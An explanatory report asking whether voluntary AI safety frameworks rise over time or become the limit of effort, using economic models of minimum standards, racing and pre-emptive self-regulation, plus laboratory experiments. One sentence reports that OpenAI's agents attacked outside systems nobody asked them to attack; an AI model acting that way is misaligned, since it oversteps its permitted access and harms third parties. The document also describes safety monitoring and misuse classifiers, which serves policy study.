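# Do voluntary AI safety standards rise over time or become the limit of effort?

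## What a safety floor is and how to tell whether it rises

The most capable AI models come from a small number of companies, called *frontier developers*, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 these companies have accepted a series of minimum safety standards, some of which they wrote themselves and others they agreed with governments. Most of the standards carry no legal penalty. Companies may keep raising these minimums, settle on them and do nothing more, or lower them once they become expensive to meet. Which of these happens matters for policy because the United States government in particular has relied on voluntary standards where it might have written rules.

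The main instruments, in order:

- July 2023, White House pledges: seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, and in September the White House (2023) announced eight more, Nvidia and Cohere among them.
- September 2023, first safety frameworks: Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI (2023) followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework.
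- May 2024, Seoul commitments: sixteen companies promised at an international summit to publish frameworks of this sort, and four joined later.
- July 2025, EU code of practice: developers who sign it must keep a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.
- January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53: large developers must now publish a framework and comply with it.
- September 2026, White House accord: six companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, though the document creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

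### Three quantities that can move apart

A *floor* is a minimum safety standard that a developer has publicly accepted, alone or with others. Anthropic's policy is a floor for one company, and the Seoul commitments are one for twenty. A *ratchet* is a process by which a floor rises and does not fall back. A floor has become a *ceiling* when developers meet it but do no more. *Erosion* is a fall in the floor through weaker wording or weaker practice.

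A safety floor can rise in at least three ways: more developers accept it, its text becomes more demanding, or developers do more in practice.

The number of developers with a safety framework is the easiest thing to count, but it doesn't show whether they have accepted the same minimum. A *safety framework* is a developer's policy on testing its models for severe risks and on what follows from the results. Twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories have published one. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists six signatories with no framework, plus IBM and Samsung, whose documents cover something else. The twelve frameworks differ a good deal in substance. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all twelve describe safeguards for released models, but only nine set conditions for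 halting a release and only eight for halting development. Cohere's framework deals with harms such as malware and insecure code, and has little to do with catastrophe.

Measuring the text of a commitment takes closer reading. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) defines a *material change* as a revision that alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses or what consequence follows. Replacing "must" with "may" is material. So is dropping an item from a list that begins with "including", because the commitment is guaranteed to cover every item on such a list. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "for example" is not material, since the item only illustrates the rule. A *silent change* is a material change that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine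 versions of Anthropic's policy alone between September 2023 and about summer 2026, so there are many revisions to compare.

Practice is the hardest of the three to observe. A company may do far more than its framework requires without saying so publicly, or it may do less. The wording of the frameworks is often too vague to check against. In its framework, for example, Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold, and an outsider has no obvious way to tell whether it has broken that promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) found this problem across the twelve frameworks.

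### How a framework works: the case of biological weapons

Most frameworks rest on what Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, calls if-then commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay it until safeguards Y are in place. Karnofsky's extended example concerns chemical and biological weapons. Few people can build these weapons, partly because few have an expert to advise them. An AI model that could stand in for the expert would enable more people to build them.

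The framework first needs a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which it calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR examined, a model reached the corresponding threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy such weapons.

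The next step is to test whether a particular model has crossed the line. Ideally, an experimenter would give determined amateurs the model and some basic equipment, give a control group the same equipment without the model, and see who ended up with a weapon. That experiment is too dangerous to run. Researchers can approximate it with laboratory tasks on harmless stand-ins, but this takes months and a lot of money, so they more often ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. These questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much help in building a weapon, but one that does well may still be no use to somebody working in a laboratory. Testers also have to try different prompts and extra tools, which may bring out abilities that the first attempt missed.

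Anthropic ran into this limit. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. It also can't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are already available. Anthropic treated the doubt as a reason to apply the safeguards anyway.

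There are two kinds of those safeguards. The first keeps users from extracting dangerous advice by training the model to refuse and by running separate classifiers that screen its inputs and outputs. The second protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training. Anthropic activated safeguards of both kinds in May 2025 under the name ASL-3.

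In Karnofsky's version, a developer whose safeguards are not ready should not deploy the model, or even store it, until they are, which in practice probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. A promise to stop training or releasing a model in this situation is a *pause commitment*. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its plans for release. The strength of a pause commitment depends partly on the rest of the document. For example, a *rival clause* lets a developer adjust its safeguards according to what competitors do, so its safety floor depends on their conduct.

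### What the three hypotheses predict

Suppose five developers put in safety effort of 1, 3, 4, 6 and 9 on a common scale, and all five commit to a floor of 4 and meet it. The two lowest rise to 4, which raises average effort from 4.6 to 5.4.

Under a ratchet, the developers at 6 and 9 stay there or go further, and the group eventually raises its minimum to 5 or 6 and does not lower it again. Under a ceiling, the leaders find that a 4 earns them as much credit as a 9, so they gradually do less until all five developers are at 4. Everybody complies, but average effort is now 4, lower than before the floor existed. Under erosion, developers lower the floor itself to 3, or leave its wording unchanged and do less and less under it.

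The number of signatories and the rate of compliance are the same whether a standard acts as a ratchet or a ceiling. A narrowing gap between developers is also ambiguous, because it can mean that laggards are catching up or that leaders are doing less. The two cases differ in how much the leading developers do and in whether the minimum later rises, but developers have no duty to report effort above the written minimum.

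The hypotheses do not cover every possibility, since a floor can also stay unchanged for years while the leading companies remain well above it. Effort can also rise for reasons unrelated to the floor. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was adding monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20%. That is a lot of compute to devote to safety, but the company's agents had recently attacked outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and its next model was approaching a Critical threshold, so the framework is probably not responsible for the whole 20%.

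### Why more capable models complicate the test

Ordinary standards apply to products that change slowly. But AI models improve between versions of a framework, so the same text may become more or less demanding.

A safety floor can require more work even when its wording stays the same. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first OpenAI model to receive that designation, which required stronger safeguards.

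Keeping a commitment unchanged can also require more than one company can do alone. Anthropic found its ASL-3 safeguards affordable but warned that the protections it had sketched for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report on securing model weights, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". A company is therefore most tempted to revise a commitment when it begins to constrain what the company does. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in the same weeks that Astra neared the Critical threshold. The timing is consistent with either strengthening the rules for a more dangerous model or loosening them before they constrain the company, and only the new wording and OpenAI's later practice can show which it was.

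A safety standard can also come to protect less without any change to its text. A promise to run a fixed set of tests loses value once every new model passes them. A list of dangers can go out of date. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, models were essentially chat interfaces, but they now browse the web, run code and act over many steps. If a developer measured how much each model helps an attacker compared with tools already on the market, every model might look like a small step beyond the last, and none might ever cross the threshold. OpenAI prevents this by using a fixed 2021 baseline, and Google DeepMind gets a similar effect by comparing with a world without generative AI.

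A developer that follows a safety floor can therefore work harder on safety every year while the remaining danger grows. Greater effort would be evidence that the floor has not become a limit, but it would not by itself show that the public is safer.

### The race to the top and its critics

Anthropic is the company most closely identified with the view that safety floors rise on their own, or at least when one company sets a good example. It calls this a *race to the top*, in which companies have an incentive to improve their safeguards rather than weaken them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives the fullest account of the mechanism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Rivals can adopt safety techniques once somebody publishes them, but Amodei gives more weight to recruiting. When a candidate picks Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell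 the companies they turned down, and after a few such conversations those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes create the same pressure. Amodei concedes that this pressure is stronger when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds up the field.

Karnofsky describes a somewhat different mechanism. If companies can release powerful models only with strong safeguards, being good at safeguards becomes a commercial advantage. This mechanism depends on the commitments actually delaying releases.

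The record gives the view some support. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, that some companies built similar classifiers against biological misuse, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then began to require frameworks. Events did happen in that order, but the order does not show whether Anthropic influenced the others. METR had introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 before any company piloted one, and Karnofsky was privately encouraging companies to adopt them. Outside pressure on all the companies at once would have produced much the same order of events. Amodei is an interested party, and he gives no figures to support his story about recruits.

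On the opposing view, competition lowers standards unless the law prevents it. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that technology develops towards whatever makes money, that regulation changes what makes money, and that a few unregulated companies racing for market share and investment are likely to produce the worst outcomes. The LessWrong essay *Don't rely on a race to the top* makes a narrower objection that I think is harder to answer.

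Customers punish unreliable models, and companies rush to fix them. But pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely, a gap the essay calls the "adoption problem". A race to the top might make four out of five developers safer and leave the fifth unchanged, and a risk such as an engineered pandemic may depend on that fifth developer.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom and asks for government support for common standards. When he signed the White House accord later that month, he told reporters that it was only "a start", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The president's adviser David Sacks presented the same document as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. In its February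 2026 policy, Anthropic warned that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", an argument that a critic of voluntary standards could also make. PC Gamer quoted the passage in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Researchers still disagree about how strongly companies push each other to raise standards when a safeguard requires substantial money or time, and whether that pressure reaches the developers who care least. Companies can also follow each other in lowering standards. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI hoped that other companies would copy the new reporting practices in Anthropic's revised policy, but worried that they would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

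## What economic models predict

Economists studied minimum standards long before AI companies adopted any, mostly for licensed professions, product safety and pollution. Their models differ on whether a minimum standard raises effort, mostly because of a few assumptions about what buyers know and how firms compete. Those assumptions need to be stated before anyone applies the results to AI.

### When buyers cannot see quality

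Leland (1979), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing*, starts with a market where only sellers know how good their product is, so buyers pay every seller a price that reflects average quality. The best sellers usually have the highest costs, so they leave first. That lowers the average quality and the price, and the next best sellers leave too.

Suppose sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a product of quality q is worth q to a buyer and costs the seller 0.6q to supply. If everyone sold, buyers would pay the average value, 50. Sellers above quality 83 have costs higher than that, so they leave. The average then falls to about 42, more sellers leave, and the market shrinks until nothing remains. If a minimum standard bans everything below 30, the average quality of the rest is 65. Buyers will pay that much, which covers even the best seller's cost of 60, so all the remaining sellers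 stay. The standard keeps the best sellers in the market without requiring them to change anything.

Leland found that a minimum standard helps in some markets of this kind and not in others. He also concluded that an industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high, which is the opposite of what critics of AI companies fear. The usual explanation is that a high standard keeps competitors out and prices up. Michael Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, confirmed that quality tends to deteriorate when it is hidden and that a minimum standard may or may not help. But when he assumed that suppliers have decreasing opportunity costs, he could no longer show that such markets generally supply too little quality.

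Both the benefit and the danger in Leland's model depend on being able to keep substandard sellers out of the market. A medical board can do this by stopping unlicensed doctors from practising, but the companies that signed the Seoul commitments can't stop anyone from releasing a model. Their minimum standard therefore neither removes the worst products nor protects the signatories from competition.

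Competition can lower quality when customers can't see it. A firm that could cheat its customers keeps quality high only if honest sales earn a premium worth protecting. Kranton (2003), in *Competition and the Incentive to Produce High Quality*, shows that firms fighting for market share can compete this premium away, which removes their incentive to produce good products. An industry association that limits entry and punishes members who fall short may then sustain quality. Gehrig and Jost (1995), in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation*, found that firms have less incentive to form such a body when monitoring is expensive or members are numerous. There are few frontier AI developers, which strengthens this incentive, but their internal practices are hard to monitor.

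### When buyers can see quality

Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, gives the best theoretical support for the idea that a minimum standard leads all firms to raise their quality. In this model, buyers can see quality, and some will pay more for it than others. Two firms each choose a quality, pay a fixed cost that rises with it, and then compete on price. They choose different qualities because with identical products they could compete only on price. A minimum standard forces the lower-quality firm to improve, which narrows the gap between the two and makes price competition fiercer. The higher-quality firm already meets the standard, but it raises its own quality to restore some of the gap.

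Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, gives numerical solutions for a model of this type. With no minimum standard, the stronger firm chooses a quality of 126.7 and the weaker one 24.1, in arbitrary units. If the same equations are solved with a required minimum of 30, the weaker firm raises its quality by 5.9 and the stronger one by about 1, to 127.6. The stronger firm's price falls from 53.8 to 51.9 and its profit from 12.2 to 11.3, despite the higher quality.

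The leader therefore responds, but by only about a sixth as much as the floor forces the laggard to change, and the gap between them narrows. This happens only once, because nothing in the model leads anyone to raise the floor again.

The result depends on how firms compete and how many there are. In Valletti's *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (2000), two firms choose how much to sell and let prices adjust, which is a gentler form of competition than undercutting each other. A mild floor then lowers total welfare, because the firms lose more than consumers gain. Both firms still raise quality, though the leader does so much less. Scarpa's 1998 model, which Pezzino restates, keeps price competition but adds a third firm, and the leader then lowers its quality.

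| Competition | Leader's response when the floor lifts the weakest firm by 1 | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms, on price (Ronnen) | +0.144 | rises |
| Two firms, on quantity (Valletti) | +0.041 | falls |
| Three firms, on price (Scarpa) | −0.061 | falls |
| Three firms, on quantity (Pezzino) | +0.012 | falls |

In Scarpa's model, the middle firm raises its quality to distance itself from the lowest-quality firm. This brings it closer to the top firm and increases price competition between them. Offering the highest quality becomes less profitable, so the top firm lowers its quality slightly, and average quality, weighted by sales, falls.

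Welfare in these models is profits plus consumers' gains. It leaves out harm to bystanders, so it is a poor guide to catastrophic risk. The leader's response is more relevant, and it is small in every row. AI developers post prices, but they also book computing capacity well ahead, which is somewhat like choosing quantities, and there are more than three of them. I don't expect this mechanism to have a large effect in either direction.

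### When good performance raises the next target

In the models so far, the minimum standard is set independently of what developers do. In practice, whoever sets the next minimum will probably look at what developers already do, and developers know this. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) analysed this problem in economic planning, where planners almost universally base future targets partly on current performance. An enterprise that does well is rewarded now but faces a harder target later, which gives it a reason to hold back. Economists call this restraint the *ratchet effect*. The name is confusing here because "ratchet" can also mean a steadily rising floor, and the ratchet effect is a reason such a floor might fail.

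In a two-year example, a developer gains 10 for each unit of safety effort above the floor, for example in reputation and sales, and loses 10 for each unit below it. Effort costs half the square of its amount. If the floor starts at 2 and never moves, the developer chooses an effort of 10 in both years, because any effort beyond that would cost more than it earns.

Now suppose the floor rises each year by half the amount by which the developer exceeded it. An effort of 10 in the first year earns 30 but raises the floor to 6, and the developer loses 10 in the second year, for a total of 20. An effort of 5 earns 17.5 and raises the floor only to 3.5, so the developer earns another 15 in the second year, for a total of 32.5. The developer therefore halves its first-year effort. The floor rises from 2 to 3.5, but total effort over the two years falls from 20 to 15. If there is a third year, first-year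 effort falls to 2.5.

The result depends on how much a developer's own performance affects its later target. If the floor followed the average of five developers, an extra unit of effort by one of them would raise the floor by only a tenth of a unit, and first-year effort would recover to 9. If the floor followed the best developer, the leader would have the full incentive to hold back, and a race to the top depends on the leader.

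Secrecy adds to the problem. In the two-period model of Tirole and Laffont (1988), the party setting the terms sees a firm's results but not its ability or effort, and can rewrite the terms after the first period. A strong first result suggests that the firm could easily do more, so an able firm has reason to hide its ability. Competition may help. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) modelled workers who restrict output for fear of higher requirements, then tested the model in an experiment. Workers restricted output substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but hardly at all when there was. A developer trying to impress many customers and recruits may be in a similar position to workers with other offers, but a developer facing one national regulator is not.

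A leading firm can also influence a minimum standard before the government sets it. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* models a high-quality firm that commits to a quality level before the government acts. The regulator then sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and welfare falls. Early voluntary action by the best firm therefore does not always lead to stricter rules.

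### Doing just enough to avoid a law

Pollution harms people whatever they buy, so it is a closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk than product quality is. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model pollution as a three-stage game. Firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to pay to organise a campaign for a law, and if they do, both sides spend money on lobbying. Finally, the firms produce and sell.

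Campaigning for a law is expensive, so consumers will accept somewhat less than the law would give them to avoid campaigning. Firms can therefore stop the law with a smaller cut than it would have required.

Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, reduce this to a formula. Let M be the effort a law would require, k the cost of a campaign to the advocates, and ρ the chance that a bill passes once they campaign. If the industry has already made a voluntary effort V, a campaign can gain the advocates at most M − V, with probability ρ. They stay at home if k is at least ρ(M − V), so the least effort that keeps them there is

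V = M − k/ρ.

Suppose an industry's costs rise with the square of its effort, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model. The law would require 100 units of effort and cost the industry 100, and a campaign would cost the advocates 10.

| Chance that a bill passes | Effort needed to prevent a campaign | Cost of that effort | Expected cost of facing a campaign | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 5 | no effort, and nobody campaigns |
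| 15% | 33 | 11 | 15 | effort of 33 |
| 50% | 80 | 64 | 50 | no effort, and it takes its chances |
| 90% | 89 | 79 | 90 | effort of 89 |

Surprisingly, the 50% row shows that a more likely law can reduce voluntary effort, because heading it off has become expensive while the law is still far from certain. Lyon and Maxwell use this to question the common view that a stronger threat always produces more voluntary action. Uncertainty about the advocates' costs can also raise or lower effort.

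In every row, effort stays below what the law would require. Firms do only enough to change the advocates' decision, because any further effort just costs them money. This is the clearest theoretical case for voluntary standards becoming the limit of effort. Maxwell and colleagues show that, under certain conditions on how lobbying works, voluntary action still leaves both firms and consumers better off than fighting over a law, because neither side has to spend money on the fight.

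The table treats the industry as one actor, though. Firms that decide separately are tempted to leave the effort of preventing legislation to others, and Maxwell and colleagues found that such firms prevent it in fewer cases. The researchers therefore favour allowing companies to coordinate on voluntary measures under antitrust law.

The study also offers some evidence. American releases of seventeen toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, when their emissions were unregulated. The study used membership of conservation groups per person to measure the threat of regulation, and found that states with higher membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. That fits the model, but companies also had to start reporting their releases in 1987, so bad publicity may account for part of the fall.

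The assumption that voluntary effort is irreversible seems to me the hardest to apply to AI. Maxwell and colleagues have in mind something like a cleaner production process built into a factory, but an AI company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes. If a law becomes less likely, the same reasoning predicts that companies will weaken their frameworks. Advocates who foresee this have less reason to drop their campaign for a law.

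### Racing against a safety threshold

In the models above, safety is a product feature or a cost. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead ask when competing firms would voluntarily slow down, which is in effect asking whether a pause commitment can survive without enforcement. They wrote the paper after Amodei called for pacing the frontier.

In one model, two firms each choose a development speed between zero (pausing) and one (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk may grow as the firm gets further above the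 threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile both firms go at full speed whatever happens. The *pacing profile* has separate instructions for firms that are tied, behind or ahead:

- Tied firms race while they are below the threshold and move at its speed once they reach it. If they are a little above it they pause until it catches up, but if they are far above it they race.
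- A firm that is behind always races.
- A firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it, given that its rival is racing to catch up. It may pause at once, race a little further and then pause, or never pause.

A leader would stop and let its rival catch up because danger depends only on the most capable firm. The leader alone can reduce that danger, and the follower adds no risk by closing the gap. The leader gives up its advantage but gains safety and a rival that will pace alongside it afterwards. If the threshold is too far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much growth by waiting and the danger would continue during the pause. Tied firms race for the same reason.

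Whether pacing holds depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit from speed. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own development raises its profit, and β the smaller rate at which its rival's development lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk in an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the true risk. They find three cases:

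- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that are tied at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

If the hazard is constant, each cutoff equals the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing down. Suppose a firm's own development at full speed adds 40 percentage points a year to its profit growth, its rival's subtracts 20, and the threshold moves at half of full speed. Profits grow at 20% a year if both firms race and 10% if both slow to the threshold's speed. Slowing together is better when the hazard exceeds the 10 points of growth given up, so the lower cutoff is 10% a year. A firm whose rival races regardless gives up 20 points by slowing, so it slows only if the hazard exceeds 20% a year.

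When the hazard is between 10% and 20%, the firms can be stuck racing even though both would prefer to pace, because neither gains by slowing down alone. For example, if the hazard is 15% and the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, then by the paper's formulas pacing forever is worth five times current annual profit and racing forever is worth four times. Under the pacing profile, tied firms that have overshot the threshold will pause only if it can catch up within about a year.

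A public floor might matter most in this middle region, because it could give each firm reason to expect the other to slow down. The theory does not predict which equilibrium the firms will reach. Experimenters have studied that question by having people and AI models play race games. In this example, a firm that cares only about its profits races even at a 5% annual chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted some of the loss to society.

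Pacing is more attractive to firms when safety progress is faster, because they give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. If the threshold moved at nine tenths of full speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall to 2% and 4%. When the risk rises with distance, pacing is also more attractive to patient firms, because they give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a model. The firms can still sustain pacing by threatening to race if they catch the other cheating, but by then the cheating firm has built a lead that it keeps. In the example above, pacing survives a delay of up to about 13 months at a hazard of 12%, but only about six months at 11%. This is an argument for having evaluators inside the companies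 who can report on internal models before release, and Fudenberg and Koh mention METR as a candidate.

The model's predictions may be too optimistic for the AI industry because of two simplifications. It includes only two firms, and it assumes that the trailing firm poses no danger, even if it is careless. The model therefore leaves out the adoption problem.

### Which assumptions fit AI

The prediction depends largely on whether buyers can tell how safe an AI model is. They notice when a model invents facts or deletes their files, so Ronnen's mechanism could work for everyday reliability. They can't easily tell whether a model would help somebody build a biological weapon, and they would bear only a small share of the harm if it did. For severe risks, the economic models of hidden quality and pollution therefore seem more accurate. Credible outside audits would help buyers judge safety but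 would not make them pay to protect strangers.

Rivals can read each other's frameworks and test each other's released models. They know much less about each other's internal models, or how much computing power and staff time each company puts into safety. This makes pacing harder to sustain and lets a company do less safety work than its peers assume.

The threat of regulation varies by place, since California has already passed a law while the White House has chosen a voluntary accord. If companies are mainly trying to forestall regulation, their minimum standards should depend on how likely stricter laws are, and could fall even as AI models become more dangerous. If companies are instead in a race to the top, the leading ones should keep raising their standards even when no law is expected.

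## What laboratory experiments show

The economic models assume that companies work on safety only for what they gain from it. People also act out of goodwill, which a minimum requirement may weaken. An employee who would have worked hard anyway may do less once the boss demands a minimum. If executives and safety staff react in the same way, a minimum safety standard could reduce effort at the developers that were doing the most.

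### When one person sets a minimum for another

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, used a two-person game to test how people respond to an imposed minimum. An agent decides how much to do for a principal, at the agent's own expense, after the principal chooses whether to set a minimum. A selfish agent would do nothing if left free, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set one. But most agents did less under a minimum than when left free. Most of those who did less said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

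When the principal sets a minimum requirement, it gets more from selfish agents and less from willing ones. Later experiments found smaller losses. When the game was repeated with new groups of students, some agents again held back, but usually not enough to cancel the requirement's benefit. Kajackaite and Werner (2015) gave participants real work and found that a minimum requirement did not significantly change their average output, though it had some bad effects on how performance developed over time.

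The effect of a minimum also depends on whom it binds. In a version of the game with informal agreements between the players, a minimum reduced effort when it applied only to the agent, but not when it applied to both players. A commitment that several AI developers make together is more like a minimum that applies to both players.

### Minimum contributions to a common pot

Each developer benefits when the others are careful and saves money by being less careful itself. Economists study this kind of problem with *public-goods games*. *Is there a hidden cost of imposing a minimum contribution level* (Kocher, Martinsson and colleagues, 2016) describes one with 144 participants at a university in Beijing. Each member of a group of four had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.6 to each member, so giving one cost the giver 0.4 and produced 2.4 for the group.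 Everyone chose once with no minimum contribution and once with a minimum of either 2 or 7 tokens.

The third column below shows what the average would have been if people under the minimum had moved up to it exactly and nobody else had changed.

| Minimum | Average without it | Average if only low givers had moved | Actual average | People who already gave more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 7.58 | 8.08 | 7.69 | fell from 10.76 to 9.10 |
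| 7 tokens | 8.44 | 10.15 | 10.92 | fell from 12.40 to 12.00 |

The low minimum barely raised total giving. People who had given 2 or less increased their giving to 4.50 on average, more than the rule required, but generous people cut back by nearly as much in total. Under the high minimum, generous people hardly changed how much they gave, and people who had given 7 or less increased their giving to 9.40, well above what the rule required.

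Contributions did not bunch at the minimum, whether it was 2 tokens or 7. Only 11% of participants dropped from above 2 tokens to exactly 2, and 4% from above 7 to exactly 7. Generous people gave somewhat less, but most still gave more than the minimum.

Some of their cutback is probably due to chance. People don't give the same amount every time, so a group selected for giving a lot once will tend to give less another time, whatever the rules. The overall averages, which don't have this problem, show a shortfall of about 0.4 tokens under the low minimum and a surplus of about 0.8 under the high one.

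*The hidden costs of imposing minimum contributions to a global public good* (Abraham, Glejtková and Krčál, 2025) found a worse result for low minimums. Participants could spend money on carbon offsets, which brought them no personal benefit, and knew that two other people would later see their photograph next to the amount they had given. A minimum of 10% of the money reduced total giving, while a minimum of 30% increased it. Under both minimums, generous participants gave less, and the others raised their giving only to the minimum. Everyone first chose how much to give without a minimum, so part of the decline may come from repeating the task.

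The generous participants also overestimated how much the rest of their group would cut back, which may be one reason they gave less themselves. Publishing what each AI company does above the minimum might correct similar pessimism among developers.

Minimums had better results in other experiments. Abraham and colleagues cite two public-goods games in which a minimum of 25% or 30% slightly raised total contributions. In *Mandatory minimum contributions, heterogeneous endowments and voluntary public-good provision*, some players had more money than others, and the required minimum acted as a norm for how much to give.

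The risk therefore seems greatest when a floor is so low that most people already exceed it, because it can then raise the contributions of only a few people and could discourage many generous ones. For AI, though, improvement by the most careless developer could outweigh a modest decline among more careful ones.

### When nobody enforces the minimum

Participants in those games could not give less than the minimum, but a company can break a voluntary commitment. *Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) compared binding and non-binding minimums. It was about the Paris climate agreement, under which countries are supposed to make each new pledge stronger than the last.

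Groups of four played a five-round public-goods game five times. Some groups could contribute what they liked. In others, members could not contribute less than they had in the previous round. Two more sets of groups followed this rule and also agreed on a starting minimum. Each member proposed a figure and the lowest became the minimum, so no one had to give more than they had proposed to meet it. The minimum was binding in one set and only a recommendation in the other.

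The table gives average cooperation on a scale where 0 is what selfish players would contribute and 100 is best for the group.

| Rules | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 46 | 31 |
| Contributions can never fall | 35 | 19 |
| Never fall, with a non-binding minimum | 49 | 30 |
| Never fall, with a binding minimum | 42 | 55 |

The rule against lowering contributions backfired. People started about 34 points lower than under free choice, and ending each game slightly higher did not make up for it. This is the ratchet effect Weitzman described, but with a different motive. People held back because a high first contribution would leave them exposed if the others gave little. AI companies can currently weaken their safety frameworks, so the result does not describe their present situation, but they might hold back in the same way if they had to promise never to do so.

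A binding minimum doubled cooperation over all five games, from 24.5 to 49.3. A non-binding minimum seemed to work just as well at first. Groups with one began the first game 18 points above the minimum they had agreed, but they began the fifth game 9 points below it. When some members gave less than the agreed minimum, others who had been cooperative began to give less too. A rival clause in a safety framework explicitly allows the same kind of response.

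Only 18 groups had a non-binding minimum. They cooperated about 10 points more overall than groups under the never-fall rule alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few groups, a modest benefit remains possible. The decline in cooperation over time matters more for judging AI commitments, because it means good compliance in the first year or two is weak evidence about later years.

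### People in an AI race

Public-goods games leave out the pressure to be first. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play the heads of two companies competing for "technological supremacy", and 340 finished. Their average age was 28, and 44% of those in the main analysis were from South Africa.

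In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. If both chose Safe they earned 1 point each, and if both chose Unsafe they earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

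Choosing Unsafe created a risk of a setback, in which a player lost everything earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equalled the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a cap of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The prize gave each player a strong incentive to be slightly less safe than the other. Over nine rounds, the expected length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one switches to Unsafe for a single round, that player wins the whole prize and can expect about 99 points, even with the 90% cap. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points with the 10% cap but only 7 with the 90% cap.

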